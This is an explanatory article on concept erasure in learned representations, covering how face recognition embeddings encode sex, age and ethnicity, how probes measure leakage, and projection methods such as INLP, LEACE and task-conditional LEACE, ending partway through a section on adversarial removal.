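# Can unwanted information be reliably removed from learned representations, and how would we know?

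## What a face embedding holds, and what removing it would mean

Concept erasure means removing a chosen property from the representations that a neural network learns, while damaging everything else in them as little as possible. It is needed because networks learn more than their task requires. A network trained only to tell faces apart also stores each person's sex, approximate age and ethnicity, in a form that a small program can read. Networks that process text have the same problem, and it occurs on a larger scale in large language models, from which developers would like to remove dangerous knowledge without making the models worse at other work. Faces are the easiest case to study because the useful task is narrow and researchers can measure both what a removal destroys and what it leaves behind.

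### How a network arranges faces

A face recognition network turns a cropped photograph into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. You can picture the embedding as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Training moves these points until photographs of the same person are close together and those of different people are apart.

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, did this with triplets of photographs: an anchor, a second picture of the same person, and a picture of somebody else. Writing $f$ for the network, they trained it towards the condition

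$$\|f(\text{anchor})-f(\text{same})\|^2 + 0.2 < \|f(\text{anchor})-f(\text{other})\|^2 .$$

The picture of the other person must lie further from the anchor than the matching picture, by a margin of 0.2. Most triplets meet this condition early on and then contribute nothing to training, so the team looked for hard ones, in which the other person's picture lay almost as close to the anchor as the matching picture. They trained on 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people. The model represented each face as a vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1.

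The later system ArcFace uses centres in place of triplets. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, gave every person in the training set a centre, which is a direction in the same 512-dimensional space as the embeddings and which the network learns along with everything else. For each photograph the training procedure computes the angle $\theta_j$ between the embedding and the centre of every person $j$. The loss for a photograph of person $y$ is

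$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}} ,$$

where $s$ is a scaling constant of 64 and $m$ is a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. The margin makes the right centre count as 29 degrees further off than it is. To lower the loss, training therefore has to pull each photograph closer to its centre than correct classification alone would require. The angle to the right centre starts near 90 degrees, as one expects of random directions, and ends near 30. The developers then discard the centres and keep the network, which can embed people who were never in the training set.

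Neither recipe refers to sex, age or ethnicity. The only label is who is in the picture.

When a person enrols in a recognition system, the system stores their embedding as a template and compares later photographs with it. Operators rarely retrain a network already in service, because a new network changes every embedding and everybody would have to enrol again (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026, *TEMPER*). Many removal methods therefore leave the network alone and transform the embedding before it is stored as the template.

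### Comparing two templates

The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|} .$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For lists of length 1, cosine similarity and distance determine each other, since $\|x-y\|^2=2-2\cos(x,y)$. Schroff and colleagues showed a few difficult pairs that a squared-distance threshold of 1.1, equivalent to a cosine of 0.45, classified correctly. The system declares a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold like this.

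Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US standards agency NIST, explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can describe how accurate such a system is. The system can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Researchers usually fix a small false match rate and report the true match rate at that setting, which is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts.

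In an imaginary test with 1,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs, a system with a threshold of 0.40 accepts 950 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs. Its true match rate is then 95% at a false match rate of 0.1%, or $10^{-3}$. At a threshold of 0.25, it accepts 980 same-person pairs and 2,000 different-person pairs, so both error rates are 2%, which is called the equal error rate. This popular summary can make a system look much better than it is. If the police compared a stranger's face with a list of 10,000 people, a false match rate of 2% would produce about 200 false matches. Öztürk and colleagues treat false match rates of $10^{-3}$ and below as the operating range of verification systems.

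### Reading an attribute out of a template

A probe is a classifier trained on embeddings to test whether an attribute can be predicted from them. Researchers call it an attacker when it represents an adversary. A probe needs training embeddings labeled with the attribute, and it must be tested on people outside the training set. Otherwise it could predict sex by matching a face to a person whose sex was labeled in the training data, which would show only that face recognition works.

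Ordinary accuracy misleads when one group is larger than another. Suppose the imaginary test also includes templates of 800 men and 200 women. A probe that always answers "man" is right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for each group. This probe is right about 100% of the men and 0% of the women, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A probe that is right about 760 of the men (95%) and 170 of the women (85%) has a balanced accuracy of 90%. With four groups, guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 25%.

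Leakage is the success of the strongest attacker anyone could build. Öztürk and colleagues report this success as balanced accuracy. Researchers can only report the best attacker they tried, so a published leakage figure is a lower bound on the true leakage, give or take some sampling noise.

### Attributes that nobody trained for

In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) tested face templates for a wide range of attributes. They used ready-made FaceNet and ArcFace networks to embed two public photograph collections. CelebA has more than 200,000 celebrity pictures with 40 labelled attributes, and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) has about 13,000 pictures with up to 73. The total of 113 counts some attributes twice, such as sex and baldness, because they appear in both collections. They then trained a neural network to predict all the labels in a collection at once from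 the template alone, using 70% of the people for training and the other 30% for testing.

The probe also produced a confidence score. The researchers ran it 100 times on each template, switching off a different random part of it each time, and took high and consistent outputs as a sign of reliability. They classed 39 attributes as "easily predictable", meaning that balanced accuracy exceeded 90% over all test images. Another 35 were "predictable", meaning that it exceeded 90% only on the half of the images with the highest confidence scores. The remaining 39 were "hardly predictable".

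Some of the balanced accuracies over all test images, in per cent:

| Attribute | FaceNet, CelebA | ArcFace, CelebA | FaceNet, LFW | ArcFace, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (male) | 98.9 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 83.9 |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 90.0 |
| Grey hair | 93.0 | 91.1 | 98.8 | 88.4 |
| Lipstick | 92.8 | 91.4 | 98.5 | 75.9 |
| Asian | no label | no label | 95.5 | 66.2 |
| Black | no label | no label | 95.3 | 63.2 |

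Noses, mouths and face geometry were harder to predict from the templates than hairstyles, beards, hats and glasses. This surprised the researchers, because a template would be expected to hold detailed information about the permanent shape of the face, and a recognition system should ignore hair and accessories. On CelebA, the probe reached only 63.4% for an oval face, even with FaceNet.

The LFW scores are less reliable because an automatic classifier produced the labels, and the team discarded 51.7% of them as unclear, which probably left the easier cases. Attributes are also correlated. Hardly any of the men in CelebA wear lipstick, so a probe that detects sex can already predict much about lipstick, and a high score for one attribute does not show that the template stores it separately.

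The weak ArcFace results on LFW, such as a balanced accuracy of 63.2% for "Black", understate what the embeddings encode. Terhörst and colleagues attributed the low accuracy to more complex patterns in ArcFace embeddings and a shortage of training data, and expected better results from more data. Their CelebA results support this explanation, since with far more pictures the probe read sex from ArcFace at 98.4%. Later work supports it too, as Öztürk and colleagues read sex from untreated ArcFace embeddings with 96.0% balanced accuracy and ethnicity, in four groups, with 90.0%. The information was there in 2020, but the LFW probe had too few examples to find it. Although a successful probe proves that the attribute is present, a failed one may mean that the pattern does not exist, that it is too complex for the probe, or that there were too few data.

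### Why the attributes are there

Training favours any feature that stays the same across photographs of one person and differs between people. Sex meets both conditions, and so does much of what people perceive as ethnicity. Nose shape, for example, varies between individuals and also differs on average between the sexes and between people of different ancestry. A network that uses nose shape to tell individuals apart will therefore place people with similar noses near one another, and those people will tend to share a sex and ancestry. FaceNet's use of hard triplets does not remove this tendency. The strangers who are hardest to distinguish from a woman will mostly be other women, so the network must learn finer distinctions, but it must still keep her apart from all the men.

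The effect is visible in commercial products too. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, tested five commercial face recognition algorithms and one iris recognition algorithm on 333 volunteers. They collected about 21.6 million similarity scores but could not see the templates. All five face algorithms gave higher scores to two different people of the same sex and race than to two people who differed in both. The iris algorithm did not, even though people and programs can judge sex and race from the eye-region pictures that iris systems take.

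To measure how much the scores depended on demographics, the team made a table for each algorithm of the average scores between all pairs of volunteers. They split each table into principal components, which are independent patterns of variation ordered by size, and checked which ones grouped people by sex and race. Demographic grouping accounted for an average of 10% of the variation in face scores, ranging from 6% to 14%, compared with less than 2% for irises. When they rebuilt the scores without the components that grouped people this way, strangers of the same sex and race stood out less. Same-person and different-person scores also moved closer together, so recognition would have become somewhat less accurate.

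Howard and colleagues' experiment shows that demographic patterns can have less influence on similarity scores. It does not fully support their optimistic conclusion that developers could build face recognition that ignores demographics with modest drawbacks. A probe might still detect demographics in the templates. The researchers had no templates to train one on, and a feature with little weight in a similarity score can still be easy to read.

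Shared appearance explains well why a face embedding holds information about sex and ethnicity, but it is a poor explanation for hats and glasses, since people take them off. Terhörst and colleagues left the question of why embeddings hold information about these accessories to future work.

### Why people want the attributes out

The most common reason for removing this information is to prevent inference without consent. A person who gives a photograph to open a door has agreed only to be recognised. Meden, Rot and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Privacy–Enhancing Face Biometrics*, describe the danger as function creep, in which an organisation collects biometric data for one purpose and then extracts health, ethnic origin or age from them for profiling or targeted advertising. A thief who steals the templates can do the same. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) adds algorithmic discrimination as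 a harm, since an unfair decision system would need skin colour, age and sex. Meden, Rot and colleagues call the countermeasure soft-biometric privacy enhancement, "soft" because traits like age or sex describe a person without identifying them.

*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The article does not list sex or age, but it also covers biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely, so a face template in a recognition system falls under it even after ethnicity has been removed. Removing ethnicity fits a different GDPR principle, data minimisation, under which an organisation should process no more personal data than its purpose needs.

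The EU's AI Act bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership or sexuality. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that this ban is narrow. It applies only if five conditions are all met, and much depends on whether the system is designed to make the inference. An operator who only stores templates from which someone else could infer race seems to fall outside the ban. Data protection law is broader here, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that processing that can reveal a special-category trait counts as processing special-category data. Some of the GDPR may soon change. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states agreed a negotiating position on amendments in October 2026.

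Fairness is a separate motive for removal. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) presents ArcFace scores for Caucasian, African American and Asian faces. In all three groups, pairs of different women scored higher than pairs of different men, so women would get more false matches at the same threshold. Pairs of pictures of the same woman scored lower than pairs of the same man, so women would also get more false rejections. Howard and colleagues describe how the clustering of similar people can affect policing. If a watchlist consists mostly of men, a man who is not on it is more likely than a woman to be falsely matched, purely because his face is male.

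Assessing privacy requires measuring what the best probe can recover from a stored template, while assessing fairness requires measuring how error rates differ between groups when the system compares templates. A method that improves one may leave the other unresolved.

### Four things that "removed" can mean

The weakest claim is that one particular probe fails to recover the attribute. The ArcFace results on LFW show that this can be very weak evidence of removal. The evidence is even weaker when the removal method used the same probe during training, because the method may have encoded the attribute in a form which that probe can't detect but a newly trained one easily could.

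A stronger claim covers every probe of a given class. The class that matters most in practice is linear probes, which multiply each number in the embedding by a weight, add up the results and decide by the total. Linear guardedness means that no linear probe does better than a constant guess, as measured by the loss that training minimises. This guarantee covers linear probes that nobody has tried, but it doesn't cover nonlinear ones. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, all the women could be in a tight cluster, with an equal number of men in a ring around it and the average woman and average man at the same point. Logistic regression, the standard linear probe, would then end up with weights of zero and give the same answer for everyone, while a probe that used distance from the centre would classify everyone correctly.

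Statistical independence rules out probes of every kind. It means that the embeddings of each group have exactly the same distribution, so that seeing an embedding tells an observer nothing about the attribute. Mutual information measures how far a template is from that state:

$$I(C;R)=H(C)-H(C\mid R) .$$

Here $C$ is the attribute and $R$ is the template. $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the template, and $H(C\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. With as many women as men, $H(C)$ is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Mutual information is zero only if the template and the attribute are independent.

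Probes can only put a lower bound on this quantity. If a probe is right 90% of the time about two equally common groups, the template must carry at least 0.53 of the one bit. A probe that is right 50% of the time gives a lower bound of zero, which we already knew. Öztürk and colleagues prove the general result that any attacker's performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information, never an upper one. Failed probes therefore can't establish independence, however many there are. Establishing it takes an argument about how the transform works, and the assumptions behind that argument need checking.

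Independence is also trivial to achieve if recognition doesn't matter. A system that stores the same list of numbers for every person leaks nothing, but it can't recognise anyone either. This failure is called collapse, and it hides the attribute only by making everything else unreadable too. Because collapse also lowers leakage, a leakage figure means little without a true match rate.

The remaining claim is that further training cannot bring the information back, and it concerns the network more than its output. Someone who steals a transformed template can train probes on it, but cannot recover the original embedding from the system if the system never kept it. If the template is independent of the attribute, no later processing of the template can recover the attribute either. Someone who has the network itself can also change its weights. A language model that has stopped answering questions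 on a subject may still contain most of what it needs to answer them, and a short round of training may be enough to bring the answers back. Recovery alone is weak evidence that the information remained, because almost any network can learn almost anything from enough data. A better test compares the treated network with one that never learned the material. If the treated network learns it much faster, or recovers it from examples that do not contain the missing facts, then the knowledge had stayed in its weights.

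## Projecting out the directions that predict an attribute

One family of removal methods treats an attribute as a direction in the embedding space and deletes each embedding's component along that direction, without changing the network. Researchers developed much of this approach on text, where they most wanted to remove gender.

### A gender direction in word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Differences between these lists are often meaningful. For instance, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that the same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes. In an embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word, the difference between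 "man" and "woman" roughly matched the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

To find a gender direction, the team took ten word pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son" and computed the difference within each pair. They then found the direction $g$ that accounts for the most variation among the ten differences. From every word that has no gender by definition, such as "nurse", they deleted the component along $g$ and rescaled the result to length 1:

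$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|} .$$

A further step adjusted gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotypes before the procedure and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also link neutral words to each other. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". They could show examples in which such links weakened, but they had no good way to measure how much of the linkage remained overall.

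Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined the 2016 embedding and GN-GloVe, a 2018 embedding whose training pushes gender into the last entry of each word's list of numbers so that users can drop it. They labelled words as male or female by their position on the he–she direction before debiasing, so in effect they tested whether a program could still predict the deleted component from the rest of the embedding.

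In one test, a clustering algorithm sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two groups without seeing any labels. In another, a nonlinear classifier called a support vector machine (SVM) learned from 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and then classified the other 4,000. The researchers also counted the male-biased words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated that count with the word's original bias.

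| Test | 2016 method: before | After | GN-GloVe: ordinary GloVe | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| SVM accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

The grouping survived because deleting one direction out of 300 barely changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" moved away from "she" but stayed close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The accuracies were measured on the most strongly gendered words, so they would probably be lower for a typical word. Some words also group together for reasons other than gender, as "mathematician" and "geometry" do. Even so, the experiment shows that one could largely recover the deleted component from the remaining directions.

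### Repeating the projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, looks for the remaining directions automatically. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Call its weights $w$.
2. Delete the component along $w$ from every embedding, $x' = x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w$. The classifier's weighted sum is now zero for every embedding, so it can no longer tell them apart. The embeddings for which this sum is zero form the classifier's nullspace.
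3. Train a new classifier on the edited embeddings and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than always naming the largest group.

An example with two numbers per embedding shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose there are equally many women and men, the women average (1, 1) and the men average (−1, −1). Within each group, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best linear probe gives the first number four times the weight of the second because it varies less, and the probe is right 87% of the time. INLP therefore deletes the direction (4, 1). But the averages differed along (1, 1), so some of the difference remains. The women now average about (−0.18, 0.71) and the men about (0.18, −0.71), and a new linear probe is right about 65% of the time. A second round would remove the remaining difference, but it would also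 remove all other information because the embeddings have only two dimensions.

Ten rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on word embeddings lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 54.4%. Removing ten directions derived from hand-picked word pairs, such as "she" and "he", lowered it only to 80.7%. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance for two groups, and clusters of the embeddings no longer matched gender. But a neural network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy.

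Ravfogel and colleagues also tried the kind of SVM that had scored 88.88% for Gonen and Goldberg, and it did no better than chance. If they had relied on this one nonlinear probe, they would have missed information that a small neural network could easily recover. The grouping by neighbours also persisted, though its correlation with the original bias of profession words fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

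Each round also removes a dimension when the attribute has two values. When Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove information about sex from short biographies embedded with the language model BERT, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Some of this damage may be avoidable, since Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on features needed for the main task. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, skipped the classifiers and deleted the direction between the two group averages. This single projection kept linear classifiers from recovering the attribute from word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it disturbed the other relations between words less.

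### LEACE and equal averages

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why a single projection can be enough. It proves that an embedding has linear guardedness, meaning that no linear probe achieves a lower loss than a constant guess, if and only if every group has the same average embedding.

One half of the proof shows that if both groups have the same average embedding $\mu$, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. A linear probe gives each embedding $x$ the score $a\cdot x+b$, so its average score in either group is $a\cdot\mu+b$. The usual training losses are convex, which means that the average loss over each group's scores is never lower than the loss at their average. Giving everybody the constant score $a\cdot\mu+b$ would therefore do at least as well as the probe.

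The other half shows that unequal averages always help some linear probe. Take logistic regression and start it from the best constant guess, which assigns everyone the probability $p$, the share of group 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is then

$$-p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0) ,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the group averages. If they differ, the slope is not zero, and a small step of the weights towards $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss.

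Many transforms make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that does so while changing the embeddings least, as measured by the average squared distance between old and new. It has an explicit formula and needs no trained classifier:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mu) .$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\mu$ is the average of all the embeddings, so $x-\mu$ is one embedding's deviation from that average.
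- $W=(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$ is the whitening matrix. $\Sigma_{XX}$ holds the covariances among the numbers of the embedding, and multiplying by $W$ rescales the cloud of embeddings so that it has the same spread in every direction. The sign $^{+}$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which works like an ordinary inverse but also copes with directions in which nothing varies.
- $P$ keeps only the part of the whitened embedding that is correlated with the attribute. It projects onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ holds the covariances between the numbers of the embedding and the group labels. With two groups there is only one such direction, the whitened difference between the group averages.
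- $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, so that the formula subtracts this part on the original scale.

For two groups the formula reduces to a short recipe, in which $d$ is the difference between the group averages and $a=\Sigma_{XX}^{+}d$:

$$r(x)=x-\frac{a\cdot(x-\mu)}{a\cdot d}\,d .$$

LEACE measures each embedding along $a$, the direction of the best linear predictor, but corrects it along $d$, the direction in which the group averages differ. In the two-number example, $a$ points along (4, 1) and $d$ along (1, 1). The formula subtracts $(4x_1+x_2)/5$ from both numbers, which moves both group averages to (0, 0) and removes one dimension. The average squared change is 3.6. Haghighatkhah and colleagues' method would delete the component along (1, 1) directly, which also makes the averages equal, but with an average squared change of 4.5.

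LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to remove information about 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT embeddings. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict the labels better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. On the biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for sex to chance, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

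### What equal averages leave behind

The cluster and the ring described earlier had equal averages but different spreads. An example with one number per embedding shows how much a probe can gain from such a difference. In two equally large groups, the number is normally distributed with mean 0, but its standard deviation is 1 in one group and 3 in the other. Because the means are already equal, LEACE changes nothing, and a trained linear probe predicts the same group for every embedding.

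A better rule uses the distance from zero. The two bell curves cross where

$$x^2=\tfrac{9}{4}\ln 3\approx 2.47 ,$$

that is, about 1.57 on either side of zero. Closer to zero the narrow group is more common, and further out the wide group is. Calling everyone beyond 1.57 a member of the wide group is right for about 88% of the narrow group and 60% of the wide one, or about 74% overall.

Even a linear rule can do somewhat better than chance here if it doesn't have to minimise a convex loss. Assigning only values above +1.57 to the wide group is right about 62% of the time. Linear guardedness limits how far a linear probe can reduce a convex loss, but it does not guarantee that every cutoff performs at chance.

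Stacking linear classifiers can recover the full 74%. A linear classifier with three classes can divide the line into left, middle and right, and a second classifier can then check whether the answer was "middle". Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, proved more generally that a linearly guarded attribute may still be recoverable from the outputs of a classifier with three or more classes, even when that classifier was built for a different task.

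Neural networks contain many nonlinear steps of this kind, so erasing an attribute at one layer may not remove it from later layers. Researchers usually measure how well a probe detects the attribute with the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that after LEACE had equalised the averages inside an image network, a nonlinear probe still had an AUROC above 0.98, and the performance of linear probes recovered within two layers. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a single attention step made an erased property almost as easy for a linear probe to read as it was before erasure.

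Belrose and colleagues deal with this by fitting and applying LEACE at each layer in turn. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction error of the language model LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the increase came from losing grammatical information rather than dimensions.

### Reading the attribute within one task group

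Groups can also have equal averages over a whole dataset but differ within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attribute could be undetectable across all the biographies but still detectable among those of nurses. Belrose and colleagues' results suggest that this happened. LEACE at first reduced the typical gap between the sexes in how often a classifier recognised a person's profession from 0.198 to 0.084. When the team retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. Such a gap can arise only if the embeddings of women and men in the same profession still differ.

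In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an organisation that shares embeddings for one permitted task and wants to hide a sensitive attribute. If the task and attribute are associated, anyone who knows the task label can guess at the attribute without the embedding. The researchers call this imputation. Conditional leakage is the additional information the embedding gives about the attribute among people with the same task label.

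The team used the labelled photographs in CelebA. They paired attributes, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", using the first as the task and the second as the attribute to hide. They chose 100 pairs in advance, and 85 had enough pictures of every combination of the two attributes. Four general-purpose image networks, CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, turned each picture into 768 numbers. None is a face recognition network, so the results do not transfer directly to stored face templates.

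The researchers fitted LEACE on one set of people, trained two attackers on the erased embeddings of a second set, and tested the attackers on a third. One attacker was linear, and the other was a neural network with two hidden layers.

A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair and network. This result follows from the formula, so it gives no evidence about other people's embeddings. On new people, the linear attacker averaged 0.538 to 0.554 across networks. The small excess over 0.5 arises because averages estimated from a sample never exactly match those of new people. The neural attacker reached 0.863 to 0.903. When attackers also received the task label, and the researchers compared only people who shared that label, the best attacker still scored 0.860 to 0.900. By this measure, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original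 conditional leakage.

Most of that leakage is nonlinear, which LEACE is not designed to remove. But He and colleagues also proved that some linear leakage within task groups is unavoidable. If task and attribute are associated, an embedding that is linearly guarded both overall and within each task group loses all linear information about the task.

To see why, take any linear score for the task and suppose that it reveals nothing about the attribute within a task group. Its average is then $g_1$ for everyone with a positive task label and $g_0$ for everyone else. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of positive task labels among people who have the attribute, and $\pi_0$ the share among people who do not. The average scores of these two groups differ by

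$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(g_1-g_0) .$$

Overall guardedness requires this product to be zero, so either the task and attribute are not associated ($\pi_1=\pi_0$) or the score carries no information about the task ($g_1=g_0$).

The second dataset in He et al., 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, illustrates the conflict. The permitted task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. If a score averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube, it will average 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one.

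LEACE has to close this gap of 0.77. If it keeps the two diagnoses equally far apart in both groups, it must lower the scores of lungs with a tube by 0.77 relative to those without one. A collapsed lung with a tube then scores only 0.23 above a normal lung without a tube. The real embeddings changed in the same direction. Linear probes detected collapsed lungs with a tube more easily than those without one before LEACE, but less easily afterward.

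An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes from the erased X-ray embeddings among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. Two common checks would not have revealed this. The linear probe on the fitting data scored 0.5, and an attacker who did not know the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

Subtracting an attribute's average effect can make the attribute easier to detect. An existing method for medical embeddings estimates how a tube shifts the average embedding and subtracts that shift from every image with a tube. Much of the shift comes from the collapsed lung rather than the tube, so the subtraction moves these images away from others with the same diagnosis. A neural attacker's AUROC for detecting the tube within diagnoses rose from 0.877 to 0.944.

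### Erasing within task groups

Since both kinds of guardedness are impossible at once, He and colleagues give up the overall kind. Their method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), computes the average difference that the attribute makes within each task group and removes those differences. In the notation used above,

$$r_{\mathrm{TC}}(x)=x-W^{+}P_C\,W\,(x-\mu) .$$

Only the projection has changed. $P_C$ covers two directions: the whitened effect of the attribute among people with a positive task label, and the same effect among people with a negative one. Fitting the transform requires the attribute and task labels for every example, but the same transform can then be applied to everyone without labels.

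On the X-rays, the AUROCs were as follows:

| Probe or attacker | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for the diagnosis | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Best attacker for the tube, knowing the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear attacker for the tube, knowing the diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Best attacker for the tube, not knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

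TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that the linear probe lost under LEACE, and leaked almost the same amount to the best attacker who knew the diagnosis. An attacker who did not know the diagnosis could predict the tube better than after LEACE, because TC-LEACE is designed to preserve the link between tube and diagnosis. It suits an organisation that accepts whatever the task label already reveals about the attribute, but not one that wants to hide the attribute from people who have only the embedding.

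TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE depends on a strong association. Across all 85 CelebA pairs, the planned test of whether TC-LEACE reduced the loss in task performance was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of that loss in the third of pairs with the strongest association, but did slightly worse than LEACE in the third with the weakest.

The guarantee also covers only the data used for fitting, and it is less reliable on new data when a group is small. Very few X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so TC-LEACE had to estimate one of its two directions from about 100 images. That explains why the linear attacker in the table did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. When He and colleagues fitted both methods on the same embeddings that would be released, the linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis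 groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. LEACE therefore left the linear leakage that the theorem predicts, and TC-LEACE removed it.

TC-LEACE does not stop nonlinear attackers (0.767 in the table). Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical edit can stop all of them without destroying the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

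## Training against a classifier that predicts the attribute

Projection methods use averages or linear classifiers to find what to delete, so a nonlinear classifier can often still predict the attribute afterwards. Adversarial removal trains a nonlinear classifier, called the adversary, to predict the attribute from the embedding, while training the network that produces the embedding to make those predictions worse. Another term in the loss rewards performance on the embedding's intended task.

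### The training loop

Write $h$ for the encoder, the network that turns an input $x$ into an embedding. A task classifier $t$ predicts the task label $y$ from the embedding, and the adversary $a$ predicts the attribute $z$. Training repeats two steps:

1. Adjust the adversary to lower $L(a(h(x)),z)$.
2. Adjust the encoder and the task classifier to lower

$$L(t(h(x)),y)-\lambda\,L(a(h(x)),z) .$$

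$L$ is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct answer. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of removal relative to the task. In face recognition, $y$ is the person's identity.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, combined the two steps by placing a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the embedding on unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$ before it reaches the encoder. Each training step then improves the adversary and moves the encoder in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

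A drawback of the reversed gradient is that it rewards the encoder most when the adversary is confidently wrong. If the adversary gives the correct sex a probability of 50%, its log loss is 0.69. If it gives the correct sex only 5%, its loss is 3.0, which the encoder's objective counts as better removal, even though reversing the adversary's answers would then give the correct sex nearly every time.

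Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, used the other common form, which pushes the adversary towards maximum entropy, that is, towards equal probabilities for all answers. If the adversary gives probabilities $o_1,\dots,o_N$ to the $N$ groups, the encoder's penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log o_i .$$

With two groups, the penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the classifier gives each group a probability of 50%. It rises to 1.52 when the classifier gives one group 5% and the other 95%, whichever group is correct.

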